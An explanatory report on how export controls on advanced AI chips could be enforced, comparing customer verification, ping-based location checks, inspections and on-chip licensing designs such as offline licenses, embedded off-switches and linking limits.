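# Chip Location Tracking and Cloud Customer Verification as Ways to Know Who Uses Advanced AI Chips

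## What does it take to know who is using an AI chip?

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Nvidia's data-center graphics processors (GPUs) are the best known, and Google's TPUs are another example. Companies install thousands of these chips in data centers and either use them or rent them out over the internet. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted who may obtain the most powerful ones, with China as the main target. Officials often don't know where the chips went or who runs programs on them, which is information they need to enforce the policy.

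Two kinds of methods could help. Hardware methods build a check into the chip, which either helps verify its own location or runs at full performance only while it holds a valid license. In customer verification, also called know-your-customer or KYC, compute providers (companies that rent out computing power) find out who their customers are, who owns those customers, and sometimes what the computing is for.

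At a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers are getting computers with the company's chips into China. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, reports that lawmakers worry both that Chinese companies obtain restricted chips through intermediaries in Southeast Asia and that they use chips remotely without obtaining any. Unlike a smuggled chip, which is in the wrong place, a rented chip may be exactly where its paperwork says it is while the wrong person uses it.

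### Why the United States restricts the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the export rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. It decides on license applications, keeps lists of companies that exporters must avoid or treat with caution, and investigates violations. The official reason for the chip controls, according to BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), is that advanced chips could be used for military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's alert to its clients, describes a wider aim of limiting the computing power that companies headquartered in China can get for frontier AI models, including civilian ones.

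The two aims require different information. Officials need to know what a chip is computing if they are worried about weapons, but if they are worried about how much computing power Chinese companies have in total, they need to know only who the user is and who owns it.

According to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, in January 2026 BIS began judging license applications for some advanced chips case by case instead of presuming it would deny them. In November it tightened the rules again. Exporting advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now requires a license unless the buyer is headquartered in the US. BIS cited the risk of diversion, in which an exported chip reaches a place or user that its export terms do not allow.

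### From the designer to the renter

An AI accelerator can pass through many companies before anyone uses it. Nvidia sends its design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs, usually TSMC in Taiwan. Other plants join the chip to its memory and mount it on a board. A server maker installs the board, often with seven more like it, in a machine with ordinary processors, power supplies and network connections. A distributor buys servers in bulk, and a hardware reseller sells some of them to a company that runs a data center in, say, Malaysia. That company installs the server and rents it to a customer in a third country, who uses it remotely.

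Every sale along the way gives someone a chance to divert the chip, as Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology explained to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. US law enforcement also has a harder time detecting diversion or intervening when chips are made abroad and never pass through the United States.

The designer sees only the first part of this route clearly. Nvidia's direct customers include board makers, distributors and server makers. In *Segment Information*, part of its annual report for fiscal 2026, Nvidia estimates that 76% of the data-center revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan traced back to end customers in the United States and Europe. So for most of that revenue, the customer Nvidia invoiced was not the user, and Nvidia had to estimate who the end customers were.

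BIS's *Part 734*, which defines the scope of US export regulations, still covers an advanced chip from a foreign factory if the factory, or a major component of it, is the direct product of certain US technology or software. Nearly every advanced chip factory depends on equipment made with this technology or software. The rule applies wherever the chip is headed.

The same regulations distinguish between exports, reexports and in-country transfers. An *export* is a shipment or transmission out of the United States. A *reexport* is a shipment from one foreign country to another, so the accelerator's trip from Taiwan to Malaysia counts as one even though the chip was never in the United States. Goods that only pass through a country count as going to their final destination. An *in-country transfer* is a change in the end user or the end use within a single foreign country. This can happen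 without the chip moving, for example if a Malaysian university lets a nearby defense contractor take over its server. Whether any of these requires a license depends on the chip, the destination and the parties.

Diversion usually happens in the middle of the supply chain. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the pattern in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor legally imports the chips into a third country such as Malaysia, relabels them, ships them to China and then disappears. By then, the chip designer and the server maker may have met all their legal obligations.

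### Where it is, who owns it, who uses it, and for what

People who talk about "tracking chips" tend to conflate four facts: where the chip is, who owns it, who is using it, and what they are using it for. A method can establish one of these without establishing the others. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, whose coordinates would be the same whether it was running regional cloud services for a US company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China.

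An invented example separates all four. Suppose a Singapore firm declares that a certain server stands in its Singapore data center, that the firm owns it, that a Danish weather service rents it, and that the Danes use it to forecast storms. Now change one thing at a time:

- The firm trucks the server across the border to a cheaper building in Malaysia. The location is false; the same owner is still renting to the same Danes, who are still forecasting storms.
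- The firm leaves the server where it is, sells it to the subsidiary of a Chinese company and leases it back. Only the declared owner is wrong.
- The Danes give their password to a forecasting company in Shenzhen, which runs storm models of its own. The server has not moved or changed hands, but it has a new user.
- The Danes take on a contract to model the airflow around missiles. Now the purpose is false and the other three statements hold.

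A location check would detect only the truck case. A careful customer check might detect the password case, but it would probably miss the missile case and wouldn't show where the machine is.

The law also treats these changes differently. The trip to Malaysia is a reexport. The missile work is a new end use, which makes it an in-country transfer even though nobody touched the hardware. The shared password is harder to classify because computing power crosses a border while the chip stays where it is. BIS (2026) acknowledged, when announcing its November 2026 rule on remote access, that cloud computing makes it increasingly possible to use American chips remotely through data centers in countries the restrictions do not cover. Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's current claims about the legal status of earlier remote-access arrangements contestable.

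It can be as hard to tell who owns a company that buys chips as to tell who uses them. In *Covert Compute*, a study for the nonprofit C4ADS, Kondi (2026) examined corporate records of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that news organizations have identified as Southeast Asia's largest importer of Nvidia hardware. Kondi found a network of ultimate owners who may have ties to China, but this does not show that any particular chip moved. Huang told the Senate committee that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that Nvidia is still investigating.

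### Owning, housing and renting a server

Who can answer the four questions depends on the arrangement under which somebody uses the chip.

| Arrangement | Who owns the server | Who runs the building | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own server, own building | The user | The user | Everything |
| Colocation: own server in another firm's building | The user | A landlord that supplies space, power and cooling | The server and all its software |
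| Renting a whole machine | The compute provider | The provider or its landlord | Nearly all the software on that machine |
| Renting a share of a machine | The compute provider | The provider or its landlord | A slice of the hardware, under the provider's own software |

A colocation landlord knows who the tenant is and how much electricity the racks draw, but usually has no login to the machines. A provider that rents out a whole machine knows which account pays for it but sees little of the work, because the customer installs the software. When a provider rents out shares of a machine, its own software runs beneath the customers' software and divides the hardware among them, so it can measure each customer's use more closely. However, several companies may then be using the same server at once.

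These arrangements can be combined. For example, a provider can keep its servers in a landlord's building and rent a block of them to a second company, which rents them out by the hour. The landlord can then confirm the servers' address and the second company can confirm the customer's name, but each may lack the other's information.

### How BIS finds violations now

Feldgoise told Tavenner that BIS relies on trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and inspections abroad. According to Feldgoise, these methods detect smuggling, and their realistic purpose is to disrupt large rings, since no enforcement effort could stop every smuggled chip.

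Trade data can reveal a discrepancy without explaining it. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz), from the research group Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Smuggling would produce such a gap, but customs statistics also disagree for innocent reasons, as when two countries treat goods in transit differently. An investigator would still need to identify the companies involved and find the shipments. To track shipments directly, US authorities have secretly placed tracking devices in selected chip shipments that they thought likely to be diverted, according to a Reuters report described in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

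The most direct method is the end-use check, a visit to the foreign buyer before BIS grants a license or after the goods arrive. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the steps. A specialist searches shipping and licensing records for risky transactions and picks one. Staff notify the foreign government or the company and arrange the visit. An officer goes to the shipment's final destination, looks for the goods, collects evidence and recommends a rating. "Favorable" means the buyer is complying, and "unfavorable" means there are signs of a violation. "Unverified" means the officer could not complete the check, perhaps because the company refused to cooperate or could not be found. A bad rating should put the buyer on a watch list, and an unfavorable one should also open an investigative lead.

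The auditors examined checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, so their figures show how inspections work but don't measure how well they work for AI chips. Officers rated 544 of the 676 checks favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. Specialists searched millions of shipping records largely by hand, using spreadsheets. Fifteen of the buyers involved in the 94 unverified checks were never put on the watch list. The auditors also found that, overall, BIS inspects less than 1% of the items exported each year.

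BIS reasonably objected to that last comparison because most US exports fall outside its authority or pose no security risk. It also argued that the Russia and Belarus checks worked because nearly 20% of them had unfavorable outcomes. But that figure includes unverified checks. Officers rated fewer than 6% unfavorable, and a check that nobody could finish is weak evidence of effective detection.

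Funding also limits inspections. The enforcement arm of BIS had $87 million in fiscal 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. For fiscal 2027, the agency has asked for 40 more export control officers stationed abroad, according to Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request FY2027 Expect Tougher Export Control Enforcement*. More officers would mean more visits, but a visit only shows what is there that day. An inspector can read the servers' serial numbers and question the manager, but can't tell who is logged in by looking at the servers, which could be moved the next morning.

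The chip designer can't fill the gap either. In written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang described a global team at Nvidia that vets potential sales and looks for warning signs, but conceded that no company alone can stop smuggling. On the government's side, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, wrote in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips will end up after the first export.

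### Five standards for comparing the methods

Researchers choose their own criteria for ranking these methods. Avellar's IAPS report, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, selected feasible, cost-effective methods that governments and companies could put in place in about a year. Comparing chip mechanisms with customer checks requires a few more criteria, because the two kinds of method fail in different ways.

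*Coverage* is the share of chips and users that a method reaches. For example, a feature built only into next year's chips does not cover chips already installed, and a requirement for American cloud companies does not apply to a small provider in Jakarta.

*Resistance to deception* is how much skill, money and luck someone would need to get a false answer accepted, whether by tampering with a server or by setting up a front company with credible paperwork.

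*Maturity* is how far a method has progressed from a design on paper, through a demonstration, to routine use on real hardware or with real customers.

*Cost* includes equipment, staff and lost sales, as well as delays and lost privacy for honest customers. It often falls on someone other than the government that wants the answer.

*Lead time* is the time between deciding to adopt a method and getting usable information from it. It can be long even for a mature method if a legislature must first pass a law or an agency must first hire people to read the results.

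## How can a chip show where it is?

No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers a message from a server in Singapore within a few thousandths of a second can't be very far from Singapore, whatever address its owner has declared. This is the basis of *ping-based location verification*, also called delay-based verification. A ping is a short message that one computer sends another to time the reply. In IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, Brass and Aarne (2024) proposed using the method to enforce the chip export controls. A later implementation plan with the same title adds many of the details.

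### How the check works

Whoever runs the system first needs *landmarks*, which are trusted servers in known places. Cloud companies already rent out suitable machines. A check then goes like this:

1. A landmark generates a random number, called the challenge, sends it to the chip and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the challenge with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature.
3. The landmark stops the clock when the signature arrives.
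4. The landmark checks that this particular chip signed this particular challenge.
5. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.
6. Other landmarks repeat the process from other places, and the chip must lie within range of all of them.

The random number has to be new every time. If the owner could predict it, they could have the chip sign the answers in advance, store the signatures on an ordinary computer in Singapore, and ship the chip to China.

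The chip signs its replies with a secret key that the manufacturer put in it. A matching public key can check the signatures but can't produce them, and the manufacturer issues a certificate that links this public key to the chip. Suppose the chip is in Shenzhen, and its owner has another computer in Singapore answer for it. That computer couldn't sign a quick reply itself, and if it forwarded each challenge to Shenzhen for signing, the reply would arrive late.

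An *attestation* is a statement about a chip's identity or state, signed with a secret key held in the chip. Some of Nvidia's data-center GPUs can already produce one. According to Alpay and Alpay's *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), these GPUs have an identity fused into the hardware and sign measurements of their own firmware and configuration. The feature is part of what Nvidia calls confidential computing, which protects a customer's data from the machine's operator. Nvidia built its own optional location check on the same feature, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). Many consumer and workstation GPUs lack this feature. Attestation also fails if somebody copies the key. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, consider this possible for an attacker with physical access to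 the chip.

Most accelerators can't run the exchange alone because they aren't built to handle network connections. As the later plan describes, the ordinary processor in the same server has to pass messages between the landmark and the accelerator. The processor must be unable to make signatures itself, or the owner could move the accelerator and leave the processor behind to answer. The server also has to open the connection, since data-center firewalls usually block incoming pings. It contacts one landmark, which gives the server's address to other landmarks near the claimed location.

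Each landmark then sends about 20 pings and keeps only the fastest reply. Congestion can only slow a message down, so the fastest reply gives the tightest limit on how far away the chip can be. This needs no new hardware in the chip. AI Frontiers reports that Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update.

### From milliseconds to kilometers

The landmark uses this formula:

*d* ≤ *v* × (round-trip time − minimum processing time) / 2

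Here *d* is the distance between the landmark and the chip, and *v* is the speed of the signal. The minimum processing time is the shortest time in which the chip could produce its signature. The formula divides by two because the signal covers the distance twice. It still holds if the message returns by a different route, since neither route can be shorter than the straight line.

Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond through optical fiber and about 300 in a vacuum. If a landmark server in Singapore gets a chip's reply 2 milliseconds after contacting it, the chip is within 200 kilometers at fiber speed, or 300 at vacuum speed, ignoring processing time. A signal to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, would need about 26 milliseconds to get there and back through fiber, even if the cable ran in a perfectly straight line.

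| Round-trip time | Limit at fiber speed | Limit at vacuum speed | Does the reply rule out Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 200 km | 300 km | Yes |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | 1,500 km | Yes |
| 20 milliseconds | 2,000 km | 3,000 km | Only if the signal went through fiber |
| 40 milliseconds | 4,000 km | 6,000 km | No |

The 20-millisecond row shows why a strict bound uses the speed of light in a vacuum. Most internet traffic goes through fiber, but radio signals travel through air at almost the vacuum speed. A chain of radio towers or a satellite link could in principle get a reply from Shenzhen to Singapore in a little over 17 milliseconds. A bound based on fiber speed would then wrongly place the chip closer to the landmark than it is. Brass and Aarne point out that beating a limit based on the vacuum speed is physically impossible.

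The processing time needs the same caution. Suppose the chip usually takes 1 millisecond to sign, and the landmark subtracts that amount. If the owner finds a way to get a signature in 0.2 milliseconds, the landmark subtracts 0.8 milliseconds too much, which makes its distance limit 120 kilometers too short at the speed of light in a vacuum. Unless the manufacturer can guarantee a minimum signing time, the safe choice is to subtract nothing, which makes the circle bigger but ensures that the chip is inside it.

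### Why a slow reply settles little

The owner of a chip can easily delay its reply, which increases the possible distance and may make the chip appear farther away than it is. The owner can't make it appear nearer than the strict limit allows, because that would require a signal faster than light. Alpay and Alpay therefore call round-trip time one-sided evidence. A quick reply to a server in Singapore shows that the chip is near Singapore, but a slow one could come from China or from a nearby building with a bad connection.

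Slow, indirect connections are common because internet traffic follows commercial arrangements between network companies, which often have little to do with geography. Brass and Aarne give the example of a message from Moscow to New York that goes through Stockholm, Munich and then Stockholm again, covering 11,050 kilometers instead of about 7,500. They also found that a round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds on average, slightly longer than one between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. Under the strict formula, 356 milliseconds gives a maximum distance of more than 53,000 kilometers. No two places on Earth are that far apart, so the measurement doesn't rule out any location.

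Honest owners on slow networks can therefore fail the check. From experiments with real ping times, Brass and Aarne estimated that a limit based on the speed of light in a vacuum would often fail to clear chips that were where they should be, perhaps in more than half of cases. The landmark's measurements couldn't rule out that these chips were in China, but wouldn't show that they were there either. If a regulator treated every such result as a violation, it would mostly be accusing honest owners with poor internet service.

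The later plan is meant to reduce the problem by calibrating the landmarks. They ping one another across known distances, and the operator draws a curve that about 95% of the results fall under. For any delay, the curve gives a likely maximum distance, usually much smaller than the physical limit. This helps honest users but gives up the guarantee, because the curve describes ordinary internet traffic and a smuggler with a private fiber line could have a faster connection than it allows for. The plan also calls for repeating the measurements over hours or days and flagging a chip only if the suspicious readings persist.

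A better remedy is to put a landmark closer to the chip and connect it directly to the chip's internet provider. How close it must be depends on the distance to the nearest forbidden territory. A chip that replies to a landmark in Singapore within about 17 milliseconds can't be in Shenzhen. Gdansk in Poland is only about 100 kilometers from the Russian territory of Kaliningrad, so a chip would have to reply to a landmark there in less than 0.7 milliseconds to rule out Kaliningrad. Brass and Aarne suggest that a few landmarks would probably be enough for each of North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. In East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, each major city or subregion might need its own.

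### How accurate the measurements are

One landmark places the chip somewhere inside a circle. With several landmarks, the chip must be where all their circles overlap. In practice, the nearest landmark's small circle mostly determines how precisely the chip can be located, because circles thousands of kilometers wide rarely exclude much of it.

Alpay and Alpay tested this on rented GPUs in 2026 using RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices with published positions. For an Nvidia B200, 169 devices responded. One reported a reply time that was impossible from its registered position, so the researchers discarded it. The other 168 placed the machine within 44 kilometers of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. The nearest device got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which limits the distance to 79 kilometers. For an older V100, the nearest useful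 device was farther away, and the result was accurate only to within 270 kilometers.

In an earlier test of a machine that was supposedly in Sofia, Bulgaria, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometers, and the measurements could not rule out Reykjavik. The difference came mainly from how close the measuring devices were to the machine, and from pinging it from many devices instead of a few dozen fixed points.

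These results are encouraging, but they cover only part of the protocol. An open network port on the host machine, not the GPU, answered the B200 pings, and nobody was trying to cheat. The distances also assume that signals travel at the speed of light in fiber. At the speed of light in a vacuum, the 79-kilometer limit becomes about 119 kilometers.

Other estimates fall in a similar range. Peiyao Sheng and colleagues designed the *BFT-PoLoc* (2024) protocol to work even when some landmarks report false results. It located machines to within 100 kilometers over much of the area it covered. The later plan cites similar accuracy in Europe with 80 landmarks. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that wants Congress to require location verification, estimates an accuracy of about 50 miles (80 kilometers).

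These figures don't all measure the same thing. A median error of 100 kilometers means half of the estimates were off by more than that, while a strict limit of 100 kilometers means the chip can't be any farther away. A government needs a strict limit to fine somebody, but a good estimate is often enough to decide whom to investigate.

Even the better results would not identify a building. Johor Bahru, in Malaysia, is just across a narrow strait from Singapore, and a 2-millisecond reply could come from either place. A landmark in Singapore would detect a firm moving its servers to Shenzhen, but probably not trucking them over the Malaysian border, as in the earlier example.

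### From cloud storage to export controls

Network researchers developed these techniques for other purposes. Many early schemes were meant to help cloud customers check that a storage company was keeping their data in the country it had promised. The researchers assumed the company might cheat to save money. Such a company is a much weaker opponent than a smuggling ring or a government. Weinberg, Cho and colleagues used ping times to check the locations of 2,269 proxy servers, machines that pass on internet traffic so that a user appears to be somewhere else.

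Brass and Aarne applied the idea to AI chips in April 2024. Their most useful step was to separate finding a chip that could be anywhere in the world from showing that a chip is *not* in a restricted country. The first is hard, and they thought it needed more research. Export enforcement usually needs only the second, which is much easier because the owner has already declared a location and the landmark only has to get a fast enough reply from the chip. They thought chip companies could do this with software alone and should probably start as soon as possible.

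In a January 2025 rule, BIS let companies seeking a special authorization for foreign data centers use delay-based checks as one way to show that chips had stayed in the approved country, according to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*. The government has since rescinded the rule.

### GPS, network clues and inspections

GPS, the satellite positioning system, is an alternative that can be accurate to a few meters, but it works poorly in data centers. Transformer notes that the signals are too weak to get through the walls. They are also easy to fake, because civilian GPS signals aren't encrypted. Brass and Aarne cite one attack that cost about $200, and another in which University of Texas researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course undetected by its instruments. A GPS receiver calculates its own position and then reports it, so a false signal produces a false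 report. Some newer satellite signals include a form of authentication, and the later plan suggests using them with extra antennas for data centers near sensitive borders.

Topology-based methods infer a machine's location from the networks around it, using clues such as its internet address, nearby Wi-Fi routers or cell towers. In cities, phones can often be located this way to within a few hundred meters. But an owner who wants to hide a machine's location can send its traffic through a proxy computer in another country. Commercial databases that link internet addresses to places offer little protection against this. Weinberg and colleagues note that the databases' locations tend to match whatever proxy operators advertise.

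Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* also lists geofencing, which limits what a chip can do outside set boundaries. A geofence needs a source for the chip's location, and is only as reliable as that source.

Inventory tools are programs that data centers use to track their machines. They are convenient for an honest company that wants to know what it owns, but they are weaker evidence for a government because the company being checked controls the software and often the location entries.

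Inspectors can also check chips in person. In the visits Avellar recommends, the company first hands over its export license, a list of serial numbers and a map of the server racks. Inspectors then check a random sample of chips against the list. The sample can be small. If a tenth of the chips are missing and inspectors choose 20 at random from a large inventory, they have about an 88% chance of picking at least one missing chip.

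But the inspectors need a reliable list to start from, and BIS often doesn't have one. Its records add up past shipments and don't show what is on a site today. Data-center operators with a special BIS approval are among the exceptions. They must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

A 2026 criminal case shows why inspectors need to do more than look at a server. Prosecutors allege that three men linked to the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, which Avellar describes, the scheme involved showing inspectors non-working replicas, with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, in place of servers that had already gone to China. Inspectors should therefore test that the machines work, and a chip that can sign a challenge is much harder to imitate than a sticker.

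Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, argues that visits must be random or at very short notice so that the owner can't move the evidence first. Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports that Nvidia will itself inspect sites in person and require neoclouds (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the US to run its Fleet Intelligence verification software.

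An auditor can inspect a site by video instead of travelling there. The auditor directs someone with a camera through the building and asks to see a particular rack, which makes it harder to stage the scene in advance. Avellar still considers a video inspection easier to fake than a visit, especially now that AI can generate convincing footage.

In a mail-in inspection, the auditor chooses chips at random and the owner has to send them in at short notice. An owner who has sold those chips to a smuggler may be unable to produce them. But an honest owner has to take a working server apart to comply, and will not want to do that often.

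### CSET's four criteria

Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared all these approaches in their 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*. Feldgoise told Tavenner they looked for methods that were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. This means an outsider should be able to confirm the result, it should be precise enough to be useful, the owner should have trouble faking it, and someone should be able to run the check again.

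Only ping-based verification and physical inspections met all four criteria. Every other method fell short on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. GPS, for example, is precise but easy to fake.

It is less clear how well mail-in inspections work. Avellar rates random return requests as highly effective, the same rating as on-site inspections and ping-based checks, while CSET does not think they are secure enough. Their security probably depends partly on the deadline. With three weeks' notice, a smuggler might be able to retrieve a chip from China and mail it in. Two days' notice would make that much harder, but it would also make it harder for an honest company on the other side of the world to comply.

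Feldgoise and colleagues recommend that BIS initially let companies use any method that meets the four criteria. CSET itself favors a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections, partly because its cost simulation found that pings were the better value. The combination also makes sense because pings can check a chip's rough location every day, which inspectors can't do. If a chip fails its pings, an inspector has a reason to visit and can narrow the location to a room.

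### Chips that are offline

An air-gapped data center has no connection to outside networks, usually because its owner wants to protect secret or valuable data. Its chips therefore can't respond to a landmark. For these sites, the CAIS Action Fund suggests periodic on-site audits, which would let the owner keep the network closed. Return requests could also work if the site's security rules allow hardware to leave.

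An inspector at such a site could still use the keys in the chips. With the owner's permission, the inspector could connect a small computer to a server, send it a challenge and check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. The inspector would not need to time the response, but would have to make sure that nothing was relaying the messages out of the building. This check would expose a replica, although some air-gapped sites would object to anyone plugging in an outside device.

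Chips are also offline for ordinary reasons. They spend weeks in shipping crates and warehouses, and Avellar notes that delay-based checks reveal little during that time. This gap matters because smugglers often divert chips before anyone installs them. A landmark can't distinguish a chip in a warehouse in Malaysia from one in a truck on its way to Shenzhen, or from a broken one. The later plan would therefore require owners to report when they resell a chip or take it out of service. If a chip stopped responding and nobody had filed a report, investigators would at least know which owner to contact.

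## How could a chip be made to need permission to run?

With *on-chip licensing*, a chip slows down or stops when its cryptographically signed license runs out. A location check, by contrast, only produces information that someone has to act on. If a check against a landmark in Singapore shows that a chip is no longer nearby, the chip still runs at full speed.

An "off" signal might not stop a smuggled chip, because the owner controls what reaches the chip and could block the signal. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, conclude that the only reliable way to switch off a chip remotely is to stop renewing its permission to run. This is a deadman's switch, like the handle in a train cab that stops the train when the driver lets go.

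These on-chip licenses are small files that the chip reads, unlike the export licenses that BIS issues, which give legal permission to ship a chip. Some companies already sell hardware this way. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Intel On Demand, which requires customers to buy licenses to unlock certain functions of a chip. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, proposed similar "operating licenses" for AI chips in data centers.

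### One license from start to finish

In 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the think tank RAND described a mechanism called *offline licensing*. As O'Gara and colleagues summarize it, the scheme has licenses that grant an allowance, meters that count use, and a throttle that limits the chip once the allowance is gone. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, worked out a version simple enough to add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the low-level software built into a device. It works like this:

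1. The owner sends a regulator the chip's identification number, perhaps with details about the owner, the location and the intended use.
2. If the regulator approves, it writes a license that contains the chip's number, an allowance of computing and a license number. It signs the license with a secret key.
3. The owner loads the license onto the chip. The file can arrive over a network, or someone can carry it into the building on a storage device.
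4. The chip checks that the license is for this chip, that its license number is higher than any the chip has used before, and that the signature is genuine.
5. The chip permanently records the license number and adds the new allowance to its meter.
6. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another license.

Petrie measures the allowance in clock cycles, the ticks of a chip's internal clock. The sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> of them, which would last just under six days on a chip that ticks two billion times a second. Ticks show how long a chip has been running but not what it has been computing. Other meters could count arithmetic operations, energy, or data sent to memory and to other chips, which would help distinguish AI training from other work. Cycles were enough for Petrie, who wanted only to switch chips on and off, and all AI chips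 can already count them.

The scheme is "offline" because the chip itself doesn't need a connection to the regulator. A reply to a ping has to arrive within milliseconds to be useful, but a license can take days to arrive. This makes licensing practical for air-gapped data centers.

### What the hardware must prevent

The owner has the chip and may want to cheat, so the chip needs several protections.

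*Secure boot* makes the chip check the manufacturer's signature on its firmware before it starts, so the owner can't load firmware that leaves out the licensing code. The owner could still try an older version that the manufacturer signed before licensing existed. *Rollback protection* prevents this with a counter that can only go up, and the chip rejects any firmware with a version number below the counter. But if a signed version has a flaw, anyone whose chip hasn't yet moved past that version can install it and exploit the flaw indefinitely.

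The chip also has to record which licenses it has used. If the record were in ordinary flash memory, an owner could copy it, use a license, and then restore the copy so that the license looked new. Petrie would instead record used licenses in fuses, tiny links that a chip can burn but not repair. Existing chips may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license burns one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses would need licenses lasting about 18 days to run for five years. Longer licenses are more convenient for honest owners, but they let a smuggled chip run for longer before it stops.

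A chip without secure memory could generate a random number at each startup and send it to the regulator to sign. An old license wouldn't match the new number. This would also make it hard to stockpile licenses for a time when the regulator stops issuing them. But the owner would have to contact the regulator after every restart. With ordinary licenses, Petrie would discourage stockpiling by asking for an attestation that the chip had used its earlier ones.

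The meter needs protection too, because an owner might tamper with the wires that feed it. The chip could compare readings from several meters and cancel the remaining allowance if they differ.

Petrie infers from Nvidia's public documents that its H100 data-center GPU appears to have the essential features already. The documents don't show how much protected memory is free, and installing the licensing code would require Nvidia's cooperation because of secure boot. Physical attacks also remain possible. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes one in which an attacker replaces the firmware, then disturbs the chip's voltage as it checks the signature so that the check wrongly passes. Petrie accepts this risk because such attacks may be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips, and because a few unlocked chips matter much less than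 a data center full of them.

### Other ways to build the control

Researchers have proposed three other main designs. They differ in what needs permission and in how much of the hardware has to change.

| Design | What needs permission | Where the check happens | Could existing chips use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline licensing | Any use of the chip | Firmware | Perhaps, through an update |
| Embedded off-switches | Any use of the chip | Thousands of circuits across the chip | No |
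| Linking limits | Fast connections to additional chips | The chips or the network equipment | Unclear |
| Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees | Whatever the current rules cover | A separate processor in a sealed enclosure | Perhaps, with added parts |

**Embedded off-switches.** Firmware licensing has one main lock, so an attacker has to defeat it only once. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of locks into each new chip. Each lock is a small circuit that generates its own random number, checks a license for that number and keeps its own usage allowance. It also does a simple job the chip needs, such as sending data left or right. When the allowance runs out, the lock stops doing that job. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the locks without damaging the circuits around them.

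Each lock needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would use at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The locks in the main version contain only a public key for checking signatures, so an attacker who examined them would find no secret. Petrie would add some locks that use different cryptography, or none, in case somebody breaks the main method.

In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 locks each and two licenses per lock per day, which comes to two billion licenses a day. Software could handle that, but power cuts would be a problem. Each lock's allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power, so a data center would need new licenses for all its locks before it could resume work. Petrie suggests making licenses last for days and sending them by satellite or courier in an emergency. Longer licenses would help during a network failure,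 but they would still be lost in a power cut.

**Linking limits.** Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. Kulp and colleagues at RAND proposed a "fixed set", in which chips in a small group, called a pod, have fast connections to one another but only slow connections to anything else. O'Gara and colleagues also describe an adjustable cap, in which each chip would check the cryptographic identity of the chips it connects to, and a regulator could raise or lower the number allowed.

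These limits should affect training much more than everyday use of a finished model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that in a common form of training, groups of chips exchange updates about as large as the model. For a model with 100 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, that is 200 gigabytes per exchange. A pod that can hold the whole model can answer a question by receiving and sending only text, often a few kilobytes. The proposal's goal is to make large training runs perhaps 100 times slower while letting people use models.

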